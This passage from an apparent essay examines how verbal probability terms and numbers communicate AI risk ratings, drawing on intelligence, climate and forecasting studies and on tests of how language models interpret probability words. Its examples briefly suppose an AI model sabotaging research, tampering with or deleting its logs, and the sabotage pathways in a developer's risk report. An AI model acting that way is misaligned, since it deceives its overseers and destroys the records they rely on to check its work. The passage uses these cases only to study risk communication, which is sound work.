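Developers' usual grades, "low" and "very low", are not on any of these scales. The IPCC uses both terms, but for levels of confidence, not probability. A reader who knows one of the scales therefore can't use it to interpret Anthropic's verdicts and has to guess which probability word comes closest.

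### The missing words below 1%

All three scales were designed for fields where a 5% probability is small. For a catastrophe that could kill millions of people, 5% is enormous, and most of the useful distinctions lie below 1%.

ICD 203 has no word for probabilities below 1%, and NATO puts everything under 10% in one band. The IPCC calls everything from 0 to 1% "exceptionally unlikely", so a probability of 1% gets the same label as one of 1 in a million, which is 10,000 times smaller. The whole ICD 203 scale, from 1% to 99%, covers a factor of 99.

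In the earlier 90/10 example, the IPCC would use "exceptionally unlikely" for both the median of 0.01% and the mean of 0.51%.

Some scales have finer divisions, such as the one the European Commission recommends for the side effects of medicines. It calls an effect "rare" if it occurs in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, and "very rare" if it occurs in fewer. AI developers could define words this way too, but people may still misread them. According to Mandel and Irwin, Knapp and colleagues (2016) described the side effects of a cancer treatment to some people with a word and a number, such as "common" and "up to 1 in 10", and to others with only the number. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that saw the words overestimated them far more.

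### Whether readers follow a published scale

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's scale on the public in several studies. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports, such as one stating that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent, and gave the probability they thought the authors meant. Some could open a table of the official definitions, while others saw the range in brackets after the word.

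The table of definitions did very little to help readers interpret the words as intended. In one study, participants opened it only about one time in eight. In another, best estimates fell within the official range 19% of the time for people with the table, 21% for people with no definitions, and 30% for people who saw the range in brackets. The average reading in that study was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", a gap of 10 percentage points. The IPCC defines the two words as at most 33% and at least 66%, which are at least 33 points apart. A later study in 24 countries and 17 languages also found that brackets worked better than the table.

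*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with the ICD 203 scale, whose bands don't overlap. The participants were 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. They read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability its author meant. One group saw only the words, a second could click on a link to the scale, a third could hover over a word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets.

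Best estimates fell within the official range 59% of the time with the words alone, 64% with the link, 65% with the mouse-over and 82% with brackets. Only about half of the people given the link or the mouse-over ever used it, although the instructions pointed it out. Those who used it followed the scale somewhat more closely, so part of the problem is that readers don't look definitions up. If a developer defines "very unlikely" in an appendix, most readers will probably never see the definition.

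Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely". Their best estimates also varied more for the negative terms, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Risk ratings mostly describe things that developers hope won't happen, so they rely heavily on the terms that readers interpret less consistently.

Wintle and colleagues also asked participants what the words meant outside a sentence. Participants gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the official 1–5%. Readers may therefore overestimate risks far below 1% when developers describe them with similar phrases. But the experiment can't show how people read words for very small probabilities, because participants answered on a slider marked from 0 to 100, and somebody who thought the phrase meant 0.1% had to choose between 0% and 1%.

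Prior beliefs may also affect how people read a rating. Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations of IPCC statements were related to their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no such link between readers' politics and their best estimates for intelligence reports, though they asked only one general question about political orientation. AI risk is probably more like climate change than like a forecast about Afghanistan, because many readers already have a view about whether the danger is real.

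### How to measure agreement

The share of best estimates inside the official range is easy to understand, but it ignores how unsure each reader is. Wintle and colleagues therefore used the overlap between the reader's range and the official one as their main measure:

overlap = shared part of the two ranges / total span of the two ranges

Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, while the standard defines it as 5–20%. The two ranges share 5–15%, which is 10 percentage points, and together they span 1–20%, which is 19 percentage points. The overlap is 10/19, or about 53%.

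Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data because they thought this measure was too harsh. ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55–80%. A reader who takes it to mean 60–75% has not misunderstood the word, since an analyst who writes "likely" means only that the probability falls within the official range. But the measure divides the 15 points the two ranges share by the 25 points they cover together, so this reader scores only 60%. Someone at an intelligence agency who wanted to keep the current system could have used this flaw to dismiss the experiment.

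Their alternative measures how much of the reader's own range falls inside the official one:

overlap = 1 − (part of the reader's range outside the official range / width of the reader's range)

The reader who answered 60–75% now scores 100%. The reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% scores 1 − 4/14, or about 71%, because 4 of the 14 percentage points in that range fall outside the term's defined range.

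Mandel and Irwin also treated faulty answers more cautiously than Wintle and colleagues, who had assumed that participants with no lowest estimate for one of the negative words meant zero and had not moved the slider. Mandel and Irwin left these answers out. They also dropped 190 answers in which the lowest estimate was above the highest, instead of swapping the two.

| What readers saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, new measure |
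|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% |
| Word, with a link to the scale | 39% | 60% |
| Word, with the range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% |
| Word, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Every score rose, but the scores for brackets were still much higher than the others. The original conclusion is therefore fairly secure, though the size of the misunderstanding depends on how it is measured.

The new measure can score readers too generously when the official band is wide. If an analyst writes "likely" and means 79%, a reader who takes it to mean 56% gets full marks. For the IPCC's lowest band, a reader who thinks of 1% would get full marks when the author meant 1 in a million. Neither measure shows whether readers learn what the author believes, because both only check whether readers follow the scale.

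### Words, numbers or both

The range in brackets helps so much that the word may not be needed. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 people from Canada and the United States. Participants saw NATO's scale, then read an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians, which included a forecast such as "unlikely" that half of them would die. Some participants saw only the word, some only the range, and some both.

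| What readers saw | Average overlap (new measure) | Best estimate within the range | Average distance from the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 40% | 21 points |
| Word and range | 72% | 69% | 14 points |
| Range only | 75% | 69% | 15 points |

Giving readers a numerical range made a large difference, but adding the word to the range had no clear effect. Among people who saw only a word, the median best estimates for both "likely" and "unlikely" were at or very close to 50%.

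Many of these readers seem to have used 50% to mean "I don't know". Of the people who saw only the word, 37% gave a best estimate between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw the word and the range and 6% of those who saw only the range. The forecast concerned half of the civilians, which may have led some people to answer 50%, but everyone read the same forecast and few of those who saw a range gave that answer. About 11% of the people who saw only a word gave 50% as their best estimate and left almost no room on either side. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people can't translate probability words into numbers. These people were no worse at arithmetic than the rest.

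The advantage of numbers remained when Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered about 50%. It also remained among people who chose to look at the scale again just before answering, so forgetting the definitions doesn't explain the advantage.

About three in ten people gave a best estimate outside the range even when it was in front of them. They may not have been paying attention, or they may have replaced the analyst's view with their own. Even if a developer publishes numbers, some readers will misread them.

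Mandel and Irwin also showed half of the word-only group a version of NATO's scale that listed the five phrases in order without percentages. Overlap was 33% in this group and 40% in the group that saw the full scale, and the groups did not differ significantly on the other two measures. Many risk matrices use likelihood labels without numbers, and their readers may be at least as confused as these participants.

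Putting a range in brackets after a probability word can cause a different misunderstanding. If an analyst writes "likely (55–80%)", the range defines the word, but a reader may think it is the analyst's estimate for this event. Mandel and Irwin give the example of an analyst who believes the probability is 75–85%, which falls partly under "likely" and partly under "very likely". Neither word's range matches that estimate. The problem is worse for rare catastrophes. A developer that believes the probability is 0.01% and writes "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)" has followed the IPCC's scale exactly, yet a reader could reasonably take the middle of the range, 0.5%, which is 50 times the developer's estimate.

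### Worse outcomes and higher readings

People read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Weber and Hilton (1990), Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) and Harris and Corner (2011) all found this *severity effect*, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models put uncertainty into words. In these experiments, people would typically read "unlikely" as a higher probability for a serious illness than for an equally common mild one.

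The condition "equally common" matters because people also consider how often something usually happens. They read the same word as a higher probability for a frequent event than for a rare one. Serious outcomes are usually rarer than mild ones, so their severity raises readers' estimates while their rarity lowers them, and researchers have to hold the usual frequency constant to see the effect of severity. An AI catastrophe would be both extremely severe and unprecedented, so a reader of "very unlikely" might choose a higher number because so many people could die, or a lower one because nothing like it has ever happened. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

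Researchers have proposed different reasons for the severity effect, and these have different consequences for AI ratings.

One explanation, which Bonnefon and Villejoubert favour, is politeness. A doctor who thinks a patient will probably go deaf may say that deafness is "possible", to soften the news. Patients know that doctors do this, so they assume the true probability is higher. Nobody needs to soften the news of a mild headache, so patients take "possible" more literally there. If this is right, readers would be expected to adjust upwards more when they suspect the writer of playing something down. They have good reason to suspect this of a company rating its own product, so they would infer a lower probability from the same words if an outside evaluator wrote them, even if the company and the evaluator had the same figure in mind.

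Another explanation is that readers are guarding against the worse mistake. If a word could mean anything from 5% to 20%, and underestimating the danger would be much worse than overestimating it, a cautious reader may settle on a number near 20%. If this explanation is right, the reader's estimate should depend on how wide a range the wording allows, not on who wrote the rating, because a reader who sees "between 0.1% and 0.3%" has very little room to be cautious.

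The cautious reading is risky if the reader uses it in a decision. Suppose a developer means 5% and a regulator reads it as 15% because the outcome is terrible. If the regulator then multiplies that probability by the number of deaths to decide which safeguards to require, severity counts twice, and the expected harm is three times what the developer's figure implies. Severity could count a third time with a grade like "low risk", which already combines severity and likelihood.

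Writers also adjust their words to the outcome, which complicates both explanations. Mandel and Irwin cite Patt and Schrag (2003) on how context affects people's choice of words. If writers pick stronger words for more serious outcomes, a reader who knows this should infer a lower probability from a given word when the outcome is serious, not a higher one. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that readers may interpret the scale's words differently depending on the size of the consequences, but did not say in which direction.

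A developer can't correct for the severity effect by choosing a milder word, because that would mislead readers who take the word literally and make the politeness explanation true of the developer. It could measure the effect in its own reports by giving two groups of readers the same sentence about different outcomes, such as a model deleting a test log and a model helping to start an epidemic. It could then repeat the test with an outside evaluator's name on the sentence. If the gap between the two groups' interpretations shrank, that would support the politeness explanation, and if it stayed the same, the consequences of mistakes would be the more likely reason.

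None of the severity experiments involved AI ratings, and their results may not hold for probabilities far below 1%.

### Words that point up or down

Someone who believes there is a 10% chance that a model will tamper with its logs could write either "There is a small chance that the model will tamper with its logs" or "It is unlikely that the model will tamper with its logs." The first draws attention to the reasons tampering might happen, and the second to the reasons it might not. Psychologists call this *directionality*. A manager who reads the first will probably ask what to do about the logs, while one who reads the second may move on to the next item.

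Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment that separates a phrase's probability from its direction, meaning whether it draws attention to the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. Some people read that there was "some possibility" that a medical treatment would help, and others read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. A separate group gave both phrases the same numerical probability, but almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment after reading "some possibility" as after reading "quite uncertain".

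An implied recommendation may be what probability words convey best. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that these words convey a recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers convey a probability more clearly. An assessor who is supposed to describe a risk and leave the decision to others can therefore influence that decision unintentionally by using probability words.

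Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" might be an honest attempt at balance, but readers can take "very low" as reassurance or "not negligible" as a warning, whichever suits them. "Cannot rule out" draws readers' attention to the danger, however small the probability is.

Positive and negative probability words don't mirror each other either. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses older human studies as a benchmark. In those studies, the average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%, instead of the 100% expected if the words were symmetrical. For example, if the average reading of "unlikely" is 18%, the average reading of "likely" is 67%.

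- "The model is unlikely to sabotage our research" suggests an 18% chance of sabotage.
- "The model is likely to leave our research alone" suggests a 67% chance of no sabotage, and so a 33% chance of sabotage.

The two sentences are equivalent on the IPCC's scale, but the second would leave the average reader almost twice as worried. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating the chances of both outcomes, such as dying and surviving. This works best with numbers, because the two percentages, such as 10% and 90%, always add up to 100%.

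The effect of how an outcome is framed is less clear. Some earlier experiments found that people distinguish probability words better when the words describe a success rather than a failure. Mandel and Irwin expected a similar difference when their report described civilians surviving rather than dying, but didn't find one.

### Arithmetic with words

A risk rating often depends on several steps that must all happen. In its August argument, Anthropic multiplies factors that it describes only in words, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Readers can't check a product like this, and even when the words are defined, the result is a very wide range.

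Suppose an attack needs three things to go wrong, and each is "unlikely" under ICD 203, which means 20–45%. If the three are independent, the probability of the attack is between:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% and 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 9.1%

The top of the range is "very unlikely", and the bottom is too low for any term on the scale. The highest value is about 11 times the lowest, compared with only 2.25 times for each separate step. NATO's definition of "unlikely" gives a result between 0.1% and 6.4%, and the IPCC's gives one between zero and 3.6%.

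The range is even wider if the steps may depend on each other, as the claims in a safety case may. If all three failures always happen together, the probability of the attack could be as high as 45%, which still counts as "unlikely".

Differences between readers also grow when probabilities are multiplied. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 10%, and another 50%. Neither reading would be very unusual, since readings of this word had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues. If a harm requires three independent steps, each rated "unlikely", the first reader puts its probability at 0.1% and the second at 12.5%, a 125-fold difference that comes from a fivefold difference in how they read the word.

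Adding up separate routes to harm causes the opposite problem. Anthropic's February report has eight sabotage pathways. Suppose an assessor calls each of them "almost no chance", which ICD 203 defines as 1–5%, and treats them as independent. The probability that at least one occurs is then between:

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8% and 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Each of the eight lines of the assessment reads "almost no chance", but their total is "very unlikely" or "unlikely". An executive who skims the lines would probably take "almost no chance" as the overall verdict.

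Safeguards add a further complication, because the assessor has to convert the probability that a safeguard works into the probability that it fails. If a harmful act is "very unlikely" (5–20%) and a safeguard is "likely" to stop it (55–80%), the safeguard fails 20–45% of the time. The probability that the act happens and gets past the safeguard is then between 1% (0.05 × 0.2) and 9% (0.2 × 0.45). A reader given only the words "very unlikely" and "likely" has no obvious way to work out either figure.

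Assessors can avoid these problems by calculating with numbers and choosing a word, if they want one, only for the final result.

### How language models read the words

Language models now read and write many of the documents that contain probability words, so it matters whether the models use these words as people do. Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked them to assign each one a number from 0 to 100. They repeated each question ten times and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

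The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and agreed with them almost perfectly about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other words a somewhat higher probability than people did. The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. People also disagree with each other most about this word, which some take to mean nearly zero and others nearly 50%.

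The inflation seemed slightly greater for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, by about 2 percentage points on average, but Petridis and colleagues treat this difference as only suggestive. If a model does use "unlikely" for somewhat higher probabilities than people do, a person reading the model's risk summary will think the danger is less likely than the model estimated. The human averages are decades old, so part of the gap could come from changes in how people use the words.

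Asking models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent, but sometimes caused errors in the smaller ones. In one run, GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a probability of 90%. Instead of answering the question, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, estimated how likely the text of the prompt was to occur naturally.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked the same model in a separate query what number that word meant.

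| Model | Average gap between the first and last number |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 points |
| Answering 50 every time | 25 points |

The larger models did well by this standard, and newer ones may do better. But a gap of 4.5 points is small only for moderate probabilities. A model that answered 5% for a risk of 0.5% would overstate it tenfold. The test can't show how often this happens, because the models had to answer in whole numbers, so they couldn't give a probability between 0% and 1%.

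Context may distort a model's reading of probability words more than a person's. Petridis and colleagues report a finding by Belem and colleagues that models give the same word a higher probability when it describes something consistent with their training. People show a similar bias towards what they already believe, but it is much weaker. A model that summarises a risk report could therefore read "unlikely" differently depending on what it learned about AI sabotage in training. A developer that uses a model to draft or summarise ratings can avoid this problem by giving it the probabilities as numbers and requiring it to copy them unchanged.

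## Whether numbers lead to better decisions

Readers understand a probability much better when it is given as a number, but they can still make bad decisions with it. Four outcomes need separate evidence: whether readers understand an estimate, whether it is accurate, whether people choose well with it, and whether they trust the person who made it. Switching from words to numbers could improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

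In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were good, and the misunderstanding contributed to his disastrous decision to authorise the Bay of Pigs invasion.

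### What rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tells this story, but it is mainly a study of accuracy. It uses 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

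All the forecasts were numbers, and Friedman and colleagues rounded each one to the middle of the range that the matching verbal term would cover, then compared the Brier scores before and after. On the ICD 203 scale, for example, "roughly even chance" covers 45–55%, so a forecast of 47% became 50%. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, so higher figures mean that rounding reduced accuracy more.

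| Rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven ICD 203 bands | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Three equal bands | 12% | 5.9% | 236% |
| Two equal bands | 31% | 15% | 562% |

A few questions inflate the superforecasters' averages. Their median losses were 1.7%, 10%, 55% and 142%, which are still much larger than anyone else's.

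Replacing numbers with seven well-chosen words therefore barely reduces the average forecaster's accuracy, but replacing them with three bands reduces it a lot. A scale of "low", "medium" and "high" has only three bands, so AI developers who use one risk the larger loss. The best forecasters lose the most accuracy, so a developer that recruits excellent forecasters and then publishes one of three grades wastes much of their skill.

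The width of the lowest band matters a great deal. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen. The squared error is 0.0001. Rounding to seven equal bands turns the 1% into about 7% and raises the error to about 0.005, 50 times as large. The lowest band in ICD 203 is much narrower, so rounding gives about 3% and an error of only about 0.001.

Friedman and colleagues (2018) also found that rounding forecasts between 0 and 14% to about 7% made the average Brier score 3.4% worse across all forecasters, but the median 0.5% better. Under a different scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median. For superforecasters, rounding made the Brier score 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. A superforecaster's 2% is therefore usually more informative than the word "remote", though an ordinary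 forecaster's 2% may not be.

This is the closest the study comes to the probabilities in AI risk ratings, but it still isn't very close. It shows that some people can tell 2% from 10%, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell 0.01% from 0.1%. The forecasters also made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. Because they all answered in numbers, the study measures how much information rounding removes, but it can't show what they would have said if asked for words.

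Developers may be able to train assessors to use finer distinctions. Forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of training, or to work in teams, could use more bands before the extra detail became noise. Education, skill with numbers and style of thinking made little difference after controlling for overall accuracy. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 bands.

### Whether assessors do worse when they answer in numbers

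Asking for a number can change the judgement itself. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) asked 208 national security officials and 1,561 people recruited online to judge how likely various statements were to be true. Most statements were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and a few were forecasts. Some participants, chosen at random, answered with percentages, and the rest chose from seven words.

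The people who used percentages did worse than those who used words. Their Brier scores were 14% higher among the officials and 11% higher among the online participants, mainly because they gave extreme answers more often. Someone who is fairly sure of an answer may start from 100% and come down only to 95%. With words, the same person might choose "very likely", which covers probabilities as low as 80% on the official US scale.

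The size of the gap depends on how researchers convert the words into numbers. Other conversions reduced it to as little as 6% for the officials and 4% for the online group. The main comparison also removed any benefit of precision, because the researchers rounded the percentages to the same values as the words. It is therefore a fair test of overconfidence but not of which format is more useful overall.

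The worst assessors caused most of the problem. Among the better half of each group, results with words and numbers did not differ significantly. This fits the rounding study, in which good forecasters lost the most accuracy when their numbers were converted to words. Training may also help weaker assessors, since the short warning about overconfidence in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* improved officials' scores. A developer with an untested panel should still ask for numbers, because using words would make the panel's overconfidence harder to see, measure and correct.

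### Choices based on words and numbers

A second experiment in the 2017 study tested the people who receive estimates. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. They saw the probabilities either as words or as percentages from the middle of each word's range, then separately rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

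| Group | Change in support for acting when readers saw numbers |
|---|---|
| 1,458 people online | −0.45 |
| 208 officials | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| 199 other officials, hostage rescue only | −0.81 |

Numbers also made people more willing to wait. In the group of 199 officials, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

More caution isn't necessarily better, and Friedman and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right. Their scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that the format changes decisions but not whether numbers improve them.

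Part of the effect may come from readers misunderstanding the words. In one version of the hostage scenario, some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, that soldiers were "very likely" to rescue them if they were, and that the raid was "unlikely" to harm civilians. The other participants saw 65%, 80% and 35% instead. According to an older review that the study cites, people typically take these terms to mean about 69%, 85% and 16%.

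| | Typical reading of the words | Numbers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful rescue | 0.69 × 0.85 ≈ 59% | 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% |
| Chance of harming civilians | 16% | 35% |

Readers given words instead of numbers may have thought they were approving a safer mission. If so, the numbers corrected a misunderstanding, and lower support was a sensible response.

An experiment with a correct answer gives better evidence about the quality of choices. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had 304 students play the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter days. The game was based on a task from Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. Each day, students could pay $1,000 to salt the roads, or do nothing and pay a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting pays off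 when the chance of freezing is above:

1,000 / 6,000 ≈ 16.7%

All the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The fourth group also received a computer system's recommendation on whether to salt, which took the costs and the uncertainty into account.

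| What students saw with the temperature | Average loss per day compared with ideal choices | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | $330 | 2.14 |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Frequency | $205 | 2.82 |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.21 |

The percentage and the frequency both reduced losses by about a third or more. Students who received a recommendation did not do significantly better than those who saw only the temperature, even though following it every day would have eliminated the loss. An AI risk rating such as "low" is often an implicit recommendation, and readers who can't see the reasons for it may ignore it too.

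These figures come from about half of the participants, because the order in which students saw more and less accurate forecasts affected the results. The experiment compared giving a probability with giving only a temperature, not with using a word such as "unlikely".

The percentage mostly helped students avoid salting when it wasn't worthwhile. When the odds favoured salting, students who saw the percentage left the roads untreated 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. This is worrying for anyone rating catastrophic risks, because failing to take a precaution against such a risk is usually the worse mistake.

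In two early studies of betting, Erev and Cohen (1990) and Budescu and Wallsten (1990), people made choices about gambles after someone else described the chances to them, and their choices were about as good whether the description used words or numbers. This is not very surprising, because misreading a probability often doesn't change the choice. If you read a 70% chance as 60%, you make a worse choice only when the price of the bet falls between its value at 60% and its value at 70%.

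Misreading matters more when the possible readings are far apart. Readers might take "very low" to mean anything from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the probability at which a developer should change its plans could easily lie within that range.

### Stating confidence separately

Decision-makers also seem able to use information about confidence if they get it separately from the probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, tested this with 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington. They distinguished three things that people may mean by confidence:

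- how reliable the available evidence is;
- how much reasonable experts disagree about the probability;
- how much further investigation could change the estimate.

Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a possible restriction on air travel. In the hostage scenario, the probability that the hostages were at the site was either 60% or 75%. The researchers separately varied whether analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether more investigation could substantially change their view.

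All three kinds of confidence affected how participants judged the proposals. The prospect of learning more affected whether they wanted to wait at least twice as much as it affected whether they approved the action, found it ethically troubling or thought it hard to defend in public. This is sensible, since there is little point in waiting for information that won't arrive.

Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this with the search for Osama bin Laden. In autumn 2010, President Obama asked intelligence officials to find out more about a suspicious compound in Pakistan. By the following spring, they had run out of practical ways to learn who lived there. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability that bin Laden was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%. Waiting longer would have increased the chance that the residents noticed the surveillance or left, and Obama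 ordered a raid.

An AI developer can have weak evidence and no affordable way to improve it, so an executive can't decide whether to wait based on "low confidence" alone. The executive also needs to know how long further testing would take and how much it could change the estimate, as in "Low confidence, and a three-month trial could move our estimate tenfold."

### Credibility after the event

People who receive estimates generally prefer numbers, while those who give them prefer words. The evidence is mixed on whether using numbers would make a developer more credible. Collins and Mandel tested the effect of numbers on credibility in two experiments with 258 and 601 people. Participants imagined that a financial adviser had told them a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had about a 20% chance of doing so (25% in the second experiment). They followed the implied advice and didn't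 invest.

If the stock then rose, the adviser who had given a number kept more credibility, as earlier research had found. The difference was large, at 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. If the stock fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" kept more credibility, by 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations. When the adviser had called a rise "likely", or given a probability of 70% or 75%, the format made no difference to credibility.

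Collins and Mandel explain this by arguing that probability words imply recommendations. "Unlikely" sounds like "don't buy", so people credit the adviser if that advice turns out to be right and blame the adviser if it turns out to be wrong. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for how clear the advice was and whether it proved right, the forecast's numerical error was no longer related to credibility.

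This could give AI developers a bad incentive to use words instead of numbers. Suppose a developer calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" and the true probability is 0.1% a year. There will be no catastrophe in 999 years out of 1,000. If readers react as they did to the stock forecasts, the developer will look more credible in nearly every year for having used words. Looking credible after an uneventful year is therefore not evidence that the rating was accurate.

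In LeClerc's game, by contrast, students who saw the chance of freezing also rated the forecasts as more trustworthy. They saw 120 outcomes, so they could learn that frost sometimes follows a forecast of a 20% chance, but readers of AI risk ratings don't get that practice.

Expressing uncertainty in numbers seems to reduce trust only slightly. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, in which they added statements of uncertainty to facts such as unemployment figures. Numeric ranges lowered trust a little, but most of the loss came from verbal caveats, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower. Those were estimates of existing facts, and people may react differently to a range for a future catastrophe.

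None of these experiments used AI risk ratings. The results on choices and trust come from experiments about hostage rescues, icy roads, company shares and official statistics, where the probabilities were mostly far above 1%. A developer could cheaply run a similar trial by giving executives or outside reviewers the same invented risk report, with the probability stated as either "very low" or "0.02% to 0.5% a year", and asking whether they would release the model.

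### Whether numbers convey false precision

The usual objection to numbers is that they make a guess look like a measurement. A US intelligence estimate in 2007 avoided them because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues mention the same worry and a less respectable one, that a number makes errors easier to expose.

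The 2017 experiment on national security decisions tested whether numbers create an illusion of rigour. It found no evidence that they made readers quicker to act, more reactive to good and bad news, or less likely to feel they needed further information. However, both versions of the hostage scenario stated that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. The result supports publishing numbers with a similar warning, but may not apply to a number given without one in a summary table.

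The objection also treats two problems as one. Excess digits are easy to fix, because an assessor who can't tell 0.2% from 0.3% can write "between 0.05% and 1%". That range is about as wide as many people's reading of "very low", but every reader can see its limits. Psychologist Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the rounding study with Friedman, told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be real, but that words and coarse scales discard information from the most accurate forecasters.

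Lohn argues that probability suits AI risk poorly because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, and gives an example in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The 95% accurately describes the simulations, but it is very weak evidence about the probability of a nuclear war, which depends on how real crises develop and how far leaders would defer to AI advice. Such a precise number can mislead readers who take it as an estimate of that probability.

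A word such as "high" would mislead readers as much as a number would. The developer needs to state exactly which event the number describes and what the evidence does not cover. It still has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision commits it to some view of the probability even if it never writes one down.

### A release decision

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model now or spend a year fixing a possible problem. The delay would cost 1 unit, in lost revenue and lost benefits to users. A catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and the delay would certainly prevent it. Releasing now has an expected loss of p × 1,000, where p is the probability of the catastrophe, so the developer should delay if:

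p × 1,000 > 1, or p > 0.1%

If the delay would only prevent some of the harm, the break-even probability is higher:

break-even probability = cost of delay / (cost of catastrophe × share of harm prevented)

A delay might prevent only part of the expected harm, because the fix could fail or a competitor could release an equally dangerous model anyway. A delay that halves the expected harm is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 0.2%, and one that prevents a tenth of it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1%.

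With a break-even probability of 0.1%, the developer can compare several ways of stating the risk:

| Published rating | Expected loss from releasing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| "Low", with no definition | Unknown | Unclear |
| "Exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale (0–1%) | 0 to 10 units | Unclear |
| "Almost no chance" on the ICD 203 scale (1–5%) | 10 to 50 units | Delay |
| 0.01% to 0.05% | 0.1 to 0.5 units | Release |
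| 0.02% to 0.5% | 0.2 to 5 units | Depends on the mean |
| 0.2% to 2% | 2 to 20 units | Delay |

"Low" doesn't establish whether a risk is below the 0.1% limit, because it fits probabilities on both sides. Most readers would expect "almost no chance" to mean that it's acceptable to go ahead, but the phrase describes a risk at least ten times the limit.

A range settles the decision if all the serious possibilities lie on one side of the break-even point. An ordinary 95% range may not include all of them. Suppose the developer is 96% sure that the probability is between 0.01% and 0.05%, but gives 4% weight to a hidden flaw that would make it 5%. The flaw alone adds:

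0.04 × 5% = 0.2%

The mean is therefore above 0.2%, and the developer should delay, even though the 95% range lies entirely below 0.1%. A developer that publishes a range should also publish the mean.

Numbers also let people who disagree about the stakes use the same estimate. A critic who puts the loss from the catastrophe at 10,000 units has a break-even probability of 0.01%. If the developer publishes a mean of 0.05%, the critic can see that the two sides agree about the probability and disagree about the stakes. The critic couldn't tell which was in dispute from a rating of "low".

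### When more testing is worth buying

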